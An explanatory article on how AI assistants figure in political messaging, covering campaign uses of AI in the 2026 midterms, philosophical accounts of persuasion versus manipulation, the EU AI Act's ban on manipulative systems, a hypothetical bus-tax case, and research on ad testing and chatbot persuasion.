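# How AI assistants should handle requests to optimize political messaging for mass audiences

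## What campaigns ask an assistant to do

Political messaging means choosing what to tell voters, which voters to tell, and how to reach them, in the hope of winning a vote or changing a policy. Candidates, parties, unions, advocacy groups and private citizens all do it. By 2026 they were using AI assistants for a good deal of it. These are models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer requests in a conversation or carry out tasks. A campaign worker can ask for a speech, get a draft within a minute, and then ask for a version as a text message, in Spanish, or for the residents of one street.

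Most of this is work that speechwriters and advertising agencies have long sold, but the same skills can be used to persuade or to manipulate. Persuasion influences what people believe or do by giving them reasons, evidence or appeals they can assess. Manipulation influences them by deceiving them, bypassing their judgment or exploiting a weakness, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Developers have to decide which requests their assistants will help with, and because opposing campaigns often use the same few products, that decision can give one side an advantage.

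### How a political message is made

A message usually starts with research. Staff commission polls, study the opponent's record and collect what voters say on the doorstep, and an assistant can read this material in bulk. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), by Higher Ground Labs, describes opposition researchers using AI to sift campaign finance data and canvassing teams using it to digest their conversations with voters. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology for progressives, so it is not a disinterested source, but consultants of both parties report similar uses. In *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a member survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 37% named summarizing or analyzing large volumes of text among the most valuable uses of AI, up from 24% a year before.

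Drafting speeches, scripts and fundraising emails comes next. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, from the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, reports on a smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals, in which 59% used AI to draft copy and 53% to generate material for ads.

The campaign then divides its audience. It might write one leaflet for homeowners and another for tenants. Microtargeting is a finer division, in which the campaign chooses or adapts a message for a narrow group or an individual using data about them. In the United States, politically aligned brokers hold thousands of data points on any given voter, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. An assistant can sort such records or answer questions about them. Higher Ground Labs reported that one congressional campaign in California connected its database to Claude so that any staff member could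 query live field data in plain language. But only 23% of the professionals in the Campaigns & Elections survey used AI for voter targeting.

Once the groups exist, each needs its own version of the message, and assistants have most obviously cut costs at this step. Higher Ground Labs described a platform for supporters who share campaign material with friends. It adapts each item to the social network and translates it, so a toolkit drafted in English can reach a friend on WhatsApp in Hindi.

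Campaigns test a message by showing different versions to comparable samples of voters and measuring what each sample then thinks or does. If support for a measure is 50% among people who saw nothing and 52% among people who saw an ad, the ad gained two percentage points, the usual unit for changes in vote share or agreement. Optimization is the cycle of producing many versions, measuring their effects and keeping what scores best on a chosen target, which may be agreement, turnout, clicks or donations. The version that wins on one target may not win on another. Large campaigns did this long before AI assistants existed. *The AI Election* (2026), from Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for regulation of technology companies, describes polling, message testing and vetting as routine before an expensive ad airs. An assistant can write the versions, draft the survey questions, analyse the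 answers and write the next round of versions.

The last stage is distribution by post, broadcast, social media, phone or text. If a campaign connects an assistant to a texting system, the assistant can send messages as well as write them. Senders can also conceal who they are at this stage. Astroturfing means making an organized or paid campaign look like independent support from ordinary people. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert, effort to shape opinion through fake identities or concealed sources. A paragraph praising a bus line could appear in a signed advertisement or in one of several hundred fake letters, and an assistant asked only for the paragraph can't tell which.

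### Campaigns and AI in the 2026 midterms

The AAPC surveyed 213 consultants in March 2026 and found that 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Daily use was higher among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (49%). Higher Ground Labs cites a survey that put daily use at 87%. Campaigns & Elections gives the same percentage for use daily or several times a week, which fits the AAPC's numbers better.

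The gap between the parties was partly deliberate. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini. Political Wire's *Campaigns Go All-In on AI* (2026) quotes a New York Times account that by the end of June, strategists in both parties were rushing to adopt the tools and meeting resistance from voters and their own staff.

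Video ads drew the most attention. In the Republican primary for a Texas Senate seat, Ken Paxton's campaign paid for an AI-made clip of his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and labelled it as AI in small print. Cornyn answered in March with an unlabelled attack ad made entirely with AI, Deseret News (2026) reported. By 4 September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on 21 October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. After the election, total spending stood at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups had made 90% of the ads, according to *Political campaigns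 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

These sums are a poor guide to what assistants do for campaigns. The Wesleyan researchers looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and visibly artificial images, and they say their count is too low. All three searches would miss a script that an assistant wrote and an actor read. It is also unclear what effect the spending had. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning to use the technology. The losses prove little about the ads, since nobody can observe how the same candidates would have done without the ads. Some uses may also stay hidden for a while. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), the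 Trump campaign's reliance on voters' social media data in 2016 became clear only in retrospect.

The newer development was using language models to reply to voters' texts. A campaign gives the model approved material, such as the candidate's record and positions, and instructions on how to engage people. A human almost always writes and sends the first text, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson told Javaid (2026) in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. If the voter answers, the model takes over. One vendor, Convos, promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language. The system also records voters' questions and complaints, which the campaign uses to shape later messages.

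The figures come from companies that sell the service, and they are broadly consistent. Deseret News reported that a Democratic-aligned group in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race hired Convos to message more than a million voters, leading to over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Another vendor, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Both work out at roughly one conversation for every hundred voters or texts. That rate is low, but it would take a great many volunteers to hold as many conversations. The favoured candidate in Wisconsin won by a large margin, so her victory is not evidence that the texts mattered.

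CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used AI texting because he wanted more voters to feel heard. Others in the trade declined to use it. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting platform, told Javaid that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, and that a disclaimer helps but defeats the purpose of talking to people. Nathan Rifkin, whose company serves progressive groups, worried that a bot would give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men sell competing products, but their objections don't depend on that.

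### Whose interests are at stake

Voters use assistants too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes how Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter facing dozens of local contests, photographed her ballot and asked Claude for help. Because Taylor was both the user and the voter Claude might influence, she could question an answer, ask for the other side or close the window.

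When a campaign asks an assistant for material, the person making the request is not the person who will read the result. The campaign worker consents to everything the assistant does, but the retiree who later opens the mailer hasn't agreed to any of it and can't ask the assistant a question. AI texting is a mixed case because the voter talks to the model, but the model is under instructions that the campaign wrote and the voter never reads. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who received up to five political texts a day, told Javaid, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

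Helping a campaign write to voters is not wrong just because the voters are absent from the conversation. Campaigns do not need voters' permission to seek their support, and speechwriters have long written for people they will never meet. But a speechwriter usually knows the client and works for one side. An assistant may not know who the client is or what they plan to do, and it may be writing for the opponent in its next conversation.

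Users have an interest in political speech, and help with wording matters most to those who cannot pay for it. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) made this point to NOTUS, a political news site, about small campaigns that need many digital ads but lack a $200,000 production budget. Louis DeSipio, a political scientist quoted in UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), made a similar point about people considering a run for school board or city council, where high-powered consultants are rare. If an assistant refuses to help, a wealthy campaign can hire an agency, but these candidates may not have that option.

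To judge a political message, its audience needs accurate facts and some idea of who is speaking. Schneier on Security's *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot* compares a hypothetical neighbour persuading readers on a local ballot initiative with a chatbot doing the same, and argues that campaigns should have to disclose the chatbot. Many voters seem to agree. Campaigns & Elections cites a poll in which 78% called it very or somewhat important for campaigns to disclose AI-generated content, but only 12% of the professionals in its survey always disclosed AI in voter-facing work.

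Both sides of a contest have an interest in fair competition. Unequal use of an assistant is not the same as unequal treatment by it. If Republicans make most of the AI ads because Democrats hesitate to use AI, no developer has wronged the Democrats. It would be different if the assistant wrote less well for one party than for the other, because neither campaign could easily notice.

The developer's power affects the other three interests. In the AAPC survey, 74% of consultants used ChatGPT, so a single company's decision about fear appeals, for example, would affect most of the industry at once. It would also affect the parties unequally, since 25% of Republican consultants used Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, compared with 5% of Democrats. Developers exercise this power partly by setting usage policies, which are rules for what customers may do with the product, and enforcing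 them against accounts. They also write behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Claude's constitution, which describe how the model itself should respond.

AI developers are also involved in elections themselves. Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) cites Washington Post reporting that only one of 20 candidates who received money connected to AI interests lost in the Texas and North Carolina primaries. On the other side, Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages about holding technology companies to account. A staff member who used an assistant to draft one of those ads would have been asking a technology company's product to help campaign against the industry.

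### Two campaigns and a bus tax

In a hypothetical town, voters will decide on a ballot measure that would fund buses with a sales tax. The campaign for the measure and the campaign against it each make the same five requests to the same assistant.

| Request | Campaign for the tax | Campaign against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A persuasive speech | Buses get people to work and to the doctor | A sales tax weighs most on people with the least money |
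| (b) Twenty versions of an ad, to test | Keep the version that raises support most | Keep the version that lowers support most |
| (c) Versions for renters, for retirees and for named voters | Reasons to vote yes, fitted to each group and to what the campaign knows about each person | Reasons to vote no, fitted the same way |
| (d) A mailer playing on older residents' fear of being stranded | If the measure fails, your bus may disappear | If the measure passes, the new routes may miss your street |
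| (e) 300 public comments in the names of invented residents | Comments urging the council to back the measure | Comments urging the council to oppose it |

In the AAPC survey, political consultants judged practices similar to two of these requests. Eighty percent called it ethical to use AI to test and optimize digital ads, which resembles request (b). Ninety-one percent called it unethical to use AI-generated testimonials from fictional voters without disclosure. This resembles request (e), although a fake quotation in an ad is not quite the same as a fake letter to a council. The survey had no question about tailoring messages to named individuals or about frightening older people.

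The paired requests can also be used to test the assistant for partisan skew, a systematic difference in help, quality or refusal between political sides that the requests themselves do not justify. The test compares the assistant's answers to mirrored prompts, which are two requests identical except that the political side is swapped. In the bus case, if the assistant writes the first campaign's mailer in (d) but balks at the second's, it may be favouring the tax. The difference may instead be justified because the draft route map shows that every existing stop stays where it is.

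## The difference between persuasion and manipulation

Whether an assistant should write the mailer in request (d), for either campaign, depends partly on whether the mailer would manipulate its readers. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what makes them manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example in which Irving has failed to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons. He could still charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, or heighten one of her fears. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulation.

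On most accounts, Irving manipulates Tonya in such cases by bypassing her reason, tricking her or pressuring her. Some philosophers hold that it is manipulation only if he also hides what he is doing. A good account for a developer would treat an honest speech in request (a) as acceptable and distinguish a fair version of the mailer in (d) from an unfair one.

### Bypassing reason

On the simplest account, manipulation changes what people do without engaging their capacity to deliberate. The usual example is subliminal advertising, where a message flashes past too quickly to notice and the viewer then buys a Coke, though the real effect is almost certainly much smaller than people imagine. By this standard, the speech in (a) is not manipulative, since listeners hear reasons and can weigh them. Unfortunately, neither is any version of the mailer in (d), however misleading. A retiree who reads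 that her bus may disappear thinks about how she would get to the doctor and then decides how to vote, so she is still deliberating, even though her information is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Irving's tactics would count as manipulation on this account either.

A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview would both be manipulative. So would the speech in (a) if the speaker described a nurse waiting in the rain after a night shift. A defender of this version could count sympathy for the nurse as part of reasoning because it is a reasonable response, but would then have to say which emotions are reasonable, which is close to the question the account was meant to answer.

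Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers the middle position that manipulators may engage people's reason but must then subvert it. In one of his cases, officials want a law that will entrench their power and enrich their patrons. They frighten the public through a compliant media, present the law as a security measure, and pass it with little opposition. Fearful citizens are likely to give too much weight to anything that promises safety. Request (d) might work the same way, though how much one mailer can distort anyone's judgment is an empirical question.

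### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's 1996 account fits the mailer better. It holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of it. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Suppose the town's transit budget shows that one route will close without new money. The campaign for the tax can then warn people on that route that they may lose their bus, because worry suits their situation. If the opponents warn the same people that the new routes may miss their street, although the draft route map keeps every stop, they create an unfounded fear. If the budget instead kept the route open and the map moved the stops, the opponents' warning would be appropriate and the campaign's would create an unfounded fear.

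Philosophers disagree about whether manipulators must know that their reasons are bad. Claudia Mills, who describes manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, thinks they must. Others judge the reasons by an objective standard, whatever the speaker believes. If the opponents' campaign manager sincerely believes that the stops will move, as she may, Mills would call her mistaken rather than manipulative, though her readers would be just as frightened. An assistant can't see what the manager believes, but it can check her claim against the map.

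The speech in (a) is harder for Noggle's account. A good speech for the tax will dwell on the nurse and pass quickly over what a sales tax would cost her. On a strict reading, this is manipulation because it draws attention away from something relevant. But most listeners at a rally expect a one-sided speech, and they can hear the other side from the other campaign. Unless the account makes some allowance for the setting, it counts ordinary advocacy as manipulation.

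Emotional advertising is also hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the 1964 Daisy ad, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover insinuates that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the ad as a textbook case of manipulation, yet its purpose was obvious, and Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. If it did manipulate viewers, the most likely reason is that the fear was out of proportion to the danger, and voters in 1964 could reasonably disagree about whether it was. Churchill's wartime speeches also stirred emotions, and Noggle thinks it implausible to call them manipulative for that reason.

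Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which can work on someone who believes nothing false. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced and could say no, but it would be awkward. Neither the speech nor the mailer puts anyone in that position, since a voter can leave a rally or throw a mailer away. A mailer that threatened to tell people's neighbours if they didn't vote would apply that kind of pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as one form of manipulation among several, so the mailer in (d) could still be manipulative in some other way.

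Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978. He defined manipulation as deceiving people or playing on a supposed weakness, so pressure counts only when it targets such a weakness. This definition fits request (d), where the campaign asks outright for a mailer that plays on fear. But it is easy to mistake a need for a weakness. An eighty-year-old woman who can't drive has more reason than most people to care about bus routes, and a campaign that tells her about a real threat to her route gives her useful information. Her weakness, if she has one, might be that official-looking envelopes make her panic. A mailer that imitated a cancellation notice would exploit that.

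### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is always hidden. They imagine a martini lover who shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, he knows what they are doing and can resist or give in, so they haven't manipulated him. But if other friends try to keep him sober by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where they know he will see them, they have manipulated him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account when they decide.

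An influence can be open even if its target can't explain the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet know roughly why it is there. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to use the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated. Voters who read a message signed by a campaign likewise know that the campaign wants their votes and has chosen its words accordingly. On this account, the signed speech in (a) is acceptable, and so is a truthful mailer in (d), even a lurid one. A false mailer is still manipulative, because deceiving people is one way of influencing them without their understanding how.

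Whether the mailer is manipulative can depend on who receives it. If the campaign sent it only to people whose data suggested that they were anxious, a recipient would not know why she had received it. Susser and colleagues consider the practices of the political advertising firm Cambridge Analytica manipulative on similar grounds. The firm said it tried to target voters' "inner demons", and voters had little way of knowing that it had tailored the ads to them. It remains unclear how well this worked.

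Hiddenness is the only condition that the three philosophers treat as necessary in that article, though close targeting makes a practice more worrying. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion article, also includes the exploitation of vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation. The choice of definition affects whether ordinary rhetoric counts as manipulation. Minnesota once encouraged people to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% of Minnesotans already did. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because its purpose may have been hidden. A speaker in (a) who truthfully announced that most of the town supports the buses would be using the same device, and if that counts as manipulation, a good deal of campaigning does too.

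Critics also make the opposite complaint, that some manipulation is open. A guilt trip can work even though its target usually notices it. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who gives in to an open guilt trip either was unable to resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on bad reasons. This reply preserves their definition, but it means a campaign could shame or frighten people as hard as it liked without manipulating them, as long as it did so openly and told no lies.

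### Manipulation with good reasons

Gorin argues that even sound arguments can be used to manipulate. Mills holds that manipulators care whether a reason works rather than whether it is good. Gorin accepts this and infers that a manipulator will use a good reason when it works best.

Gorin thinks a politician can manipulate voters even when they act on good arguments for the right policies. His example is Candidate Green, who is running for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions but knows she can't win on that issue. She consults polling experts, adopts the most popular positions on everything else whether or not she supports them, and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that these positions are also the right ones. Once in office, she pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose.

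One reply is that Green's arguments were sound and she manipulated voters by concealing her real aim. Philosophers who define manipulation by hidden intentions could give this reply, although they have trouble with the nagging teenager, whose intentions are plain. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* instead describes manipulators as people who are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Green chose her positions by their popularity, so it was luck that the arguments for them were good. Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition covers cases in which a manipulator leads people to do the right thing for the wrong reason, but it helps less here because Green's voters seem to have had the right reasons.

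Klenk's account is a problem for campaigns, because speechwriters routinely choose among true arguments by asking which one audiences will receive best. If choosing this way is enough to count as negligence, then request (a) is suspect whenever a pollster has advised on it, and the testing in request (b) is suspect by design. A milder reading seems more plausible, in which a campaign may use its most effective argument if it has taken care to check that the argument is sound.

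Looking at carelessness also offers a way to decide whether software can manipulate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a digital platform and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm has no human-like intentions, but it could settle on techniques that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them, and the effect on voters would be the same. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent, while others would consider whether the designer took enough care.

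### What a ghostwriter owes the audience

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets a demanding standard for honest persuasion. Speakers should offer only the reasons that persuade them, and should arouse only emotions that they feel themselves, for the same reasons. In Noggle's example, a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may come to support the other party should not make voters fear it by portraying immigrants as criminals. Few ghostwriters could meet this standard themselves, and an assistant that writes for both bus campaigns could not.

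But the ghostwriter may not be the one who has to meet it. A speech may have many authors and an ad may have dozens, and Noggle asks whose attitudes should count. They could be everyone's, the majority's, or those of the person who makes the final decision or delivers the message. For a speech, the most convincing choice is the person who delivers it. She presents the words as her own and takes the blame if they are false. Her audience relies on her sincerity and has little reason to care whether her writer agreed with her.

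A ghostwriter therefore owes the audience some honesty about the facts, but doesn't have to believe in the cause. If he knows that the bus stops will stay and writes that they will be removed, he has helped to deceive the audience, whatever the speaker believes. The same is true if he helps a client pose as someone else. Under a similar rule, barristers may argue for a client whose case they doubt, but may not present evidence they know to be false.

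Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and an assistant's relationship with a user depends on the request. When a user asks whether a ballot measure would cut a bus route, the assistant is speaking for itself. The user relies on the answer, so it should be accurate and candid about what nobody knows yet. When a campaign asks for a speech, a line such as "this measure will keep our town moving" is the campaign's claim, and the assistant is not asserting it, just as a speechwriter would not be. A single reply can contain both kinds of statement. If the assistant adds a ridership figure to the speech, the campaign will reasonably assume that the figure is real, so an invented one would deceive the campaign even before the speech is given.

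The duties are strictest when an assistant tries to change the mind of the person it is talking to. It can adjust each reply to whatever has just worked on that person, and nobody else reads the reply first. A voter who asks for help with her ballot may believe that she is getting neutral advice. An assistant that quietly steered her toward voting for a bus tax would influence her covertly, even if every sentence were true. A campaign's texting bot is more justified in arguing for its side if the voter knows which side it represents.

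### The legal test in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts part of this debate into law. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies only to systems that meet every condition.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains that manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence. These techniques include ones that people notice but can't resist, so the law covers more than the hidden-influence account does. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because a system may learn such techniques from its training data.

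The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Lawful persuasion does not distort behaviour in this way. The distorted behaviour must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. The main types of harm in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Whether a harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether it is reversible.

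Article 5(1)(b) deals with systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, but the conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm still apply.

Most campaign copy falls outside both provisions. The speech in (a) is ordinary persuasion. The mailer in (d) comes closer, because the campaign aims it at older people and a false version would be deceptive, but harm would be difficult to show. Losing a bus could seriously hurt someone who depends on it, but that loss would follow from the result of the whole vote and would be hard to trace to one mailer. The guidelines mention broader societal harms, but mainly as compounding the other kinds. Even the 300 invented residents in request (e) might not meet the harm condition, though they are plainly deceptive. A chatbot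 that frightened retirees into giving a campaign their savings would be a much stronger case. It is also less clear how the article applies when a person edits and posts an assistant's draft than when a chatbot tries to influence a voter directly.

The European Commission favours a narrow reading of Article 5's prohibitions, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. It still expects developers to take proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse and to exclude prohibited uses in their terms. A practice that Article 5 permits may still be illegal under other laws, such as data protection law.

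There is little experience with the prohibitions so far. They have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them were due to apply only from 2 August 2026. In the consultation behind the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states present saw no need yet to change the list of prohibitions.

### Four questions to ask of a request

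An assistant needs a test that is stricter than Article 5 and doesn't depend on settling what counts as manipulation. Anne Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether it is a problem. Four such features are often visible in the request itself.

The assistant can check whether a claim in the opponents' mailer is false by comparing it with the route map or, if it has no map, by asking the campaign for the source of the claim. If the claim is false, the assistant can refuse to write that existing stops will disappear and still write a mailer about the cost of the tax. Predictions need more latitude, since "your bus may disappear" can be a fair warning even if the route is kept.

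One test for manipulation is whether a message conceals its source. A ghostwritten speech passes because the person who delivers it is accountable for it. The comments in request (e) fail, whichever campaign asks for them, because they are attributed to residents who do not exist. A hidden sponsor can be harder to spot from the request alone.

The assistant should consider whether the plan depends on a weakness in its audience. Older residents' need for transport is a legitimate subject for a mailer, but wording that would confuse people with failing memories would exploit a weakness, as would targeting people just after a bereavement. The phrase "playing on fear" in request (d) is ambiguous, and the assistant can resolve this by writing about the real risk to the route in proportion to the evidence.

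An assistant can test a message for manipulation by asking whether it would fail if the audience knew how it worked. Alan Strudler counts it as manipulation when a chain of events has the desired effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The assistant can imagine an honest explanation printed at the bottom of a campaign mailer. "We sent you this because you live on a route that may close" would do the campaign little damage, but "We sent you this because you scare easily, and your stop is safe" would ruin it. A message can become slightly less effective and still pass, since most rhetoric works slightly less well once it has been explained. Passing doesn't make a message acceptable, because a mailer that shames people into voting may also still work after the explanation.

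The answers can only be as good as the information in the request. Candidate Green's speeches would pass all four questions, because she would have no reason to tell the assistant about her plans for emissions.

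## Testing and optimizing messages for a mass audience

In request (b), each bus campaign wants twenty versions of an ad so it can keep the one that increases support the most. The assistant can check each version as it would a single mailer, for example for false claims or a hidden source. But once testing starts, the campaign chooses which version the public sees by its score, and nobody in the campaign may know why that version won. How much this should worry a developer depends on how many votes testing gains and what kind of message tends to win.

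### How the loop works

To test its twenty versions, the campaign for the tax would have a survey company randomly assign each voter in a sample to see either one of the versions or, in the control group, an unrelated ad. Because the assignment is random, the difference in support between one version's group and the control group is an estimate of that version's effect. The campaign can then have the assistant write twenty variations on the version that scored highest and test again.

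The gain from one round of testing depends on how much the versions' true effects differ. Suppose a campaign tests twenty versions whose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about two-thirds of them are within half a point of the average. The best of twenty draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect measurement, the campaign would therefore gain an average of about 0.93 points (1.87 × 0.5) over a version chosen at random.

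If a survey shows each version to 2,500 people and opinion is evenly split, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1 point, twice the standard deviation of the ads' real effects. The variance of the scores is then 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and only a fifth of it comes from real differences between the ads. The top scorer will appear to beat the average by about 1.87 × √1.25, or 2.1 points, but its expected real advantage is only a fifth of that, 1.87 × 0.25 / √1.25, or about 0.42 points. A campaign that treats the scores as real effects will, on average, overestimate its winner's lead about fivefold.

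An assistant makes the versions almost free, but it doesn't reduce the cost of respondents. This test needs 50,000, which may be more than the number of voters in the town. If the campaign spread the same 50,000 people over a hundred versions, the error on each score would rise to about 2.2 points and the expected gain would fall to 0.27. With five versions, the expected gain would be 0.41, nearly the same as with twenty. Further rounds help because the campaign can drop weak versions and use its remaining respondents to test strong ones, but the number of respondents still limits how many versions it can test on real people.

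### What testing is worth to a campaign

A standard deviation of half a point in the effects of different ads is realistic. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 617 ads, all on the Democratic side, and more than 500,000 respondents. It is complete, so campaigns could not withhold embarrassing results. In the 2020 races below the presidency, the average ad raised support by 1.2 points immediately after viewing, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5. Both numbers were smaller in the presidential race (0.8 and 0.3) and larger in 2018 (2.3 and 1.5). In all three cases, it was common for an ad to be 50% more effective than average.

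Research assistants also coded the ads for features that academics and consultants believe make ads persuasive, such as a negative tone, an ordinary citizen as the speaker, new facts or an appeal to anger. Few of these features predicted an ad's effect, and those that seemed to work in 2018 didn't work in 2020. An AI assistant therefore probably can't tell a campaign in advance which of its twenty versions is best. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* similarly reports that the top tenth of ads in its tests could persuade people whatever issue the ads were about. Swayable sells these tests and says it ran them in 2025 for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

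Testing helps rich campaigns most, because a better ad is worth more to a campaign that can afford to show it to millions of people. Simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on experiments. If one bus campaign has ten times the money of the other, an assistant will give both good drafts, but only the richer campaign will be able to test which draft works.

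All these effects come from surveys that measured opinion minutes after people watched an ad. Field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which real voters a campaign will contact, find much smaller effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine they ran with a national door-to-door canvassing organization. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Early contact often changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns that invested heavily in finding voters who might care also had some success against candidates with unusually unpopular positions.

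Advertising studies mostly find small effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites an estimate that seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican television ads in a presidential campaign raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 points, largely by changing who voted. In 2020, about 140 Facebook and Instagram ads, mostly from the side people already favoured, had a negligible effect on attitudes.

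The bus tax may be an exception. Kalla and Broockman found meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. They also point out that persuading one voter can change the margin by two votes, because the opponent loses one and the campaign gains one. Suppose 20,000 people vote on the tax, all of them see the winning ad, and its extra 0.42 points last until election day. That would move 84 votes and change the margin by 168. Most campaigns would welcome that gain, but it would decide only a very close contest, and in practice many voters would miss the ad or forget it.

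### Chatbots against ads and human persuaders

The largest effects in research on AI persuasion come from conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These percentages imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points on the agreement scale, which does not mean that seven people in a hundred changed sides.

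Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign video ads in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. In the first, some people watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an ad. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault had shown participants a blank page instead of the ad. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples.

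Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok models were generally the least. In the second experiment, every model moved people further towards the liberal position than towards the conservative one. Each participant heard the case against their own view, so the liberal and conservative arguments were tested on different people, and the gap doesn't show that the models argue better for liberals. The benchmark also compares chatbot conversations with short videos, so the format differs as well as the author. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and answered objections, which a short video can't do, so the results are little evidence of whether an AI-written ad would beat one from an agency.

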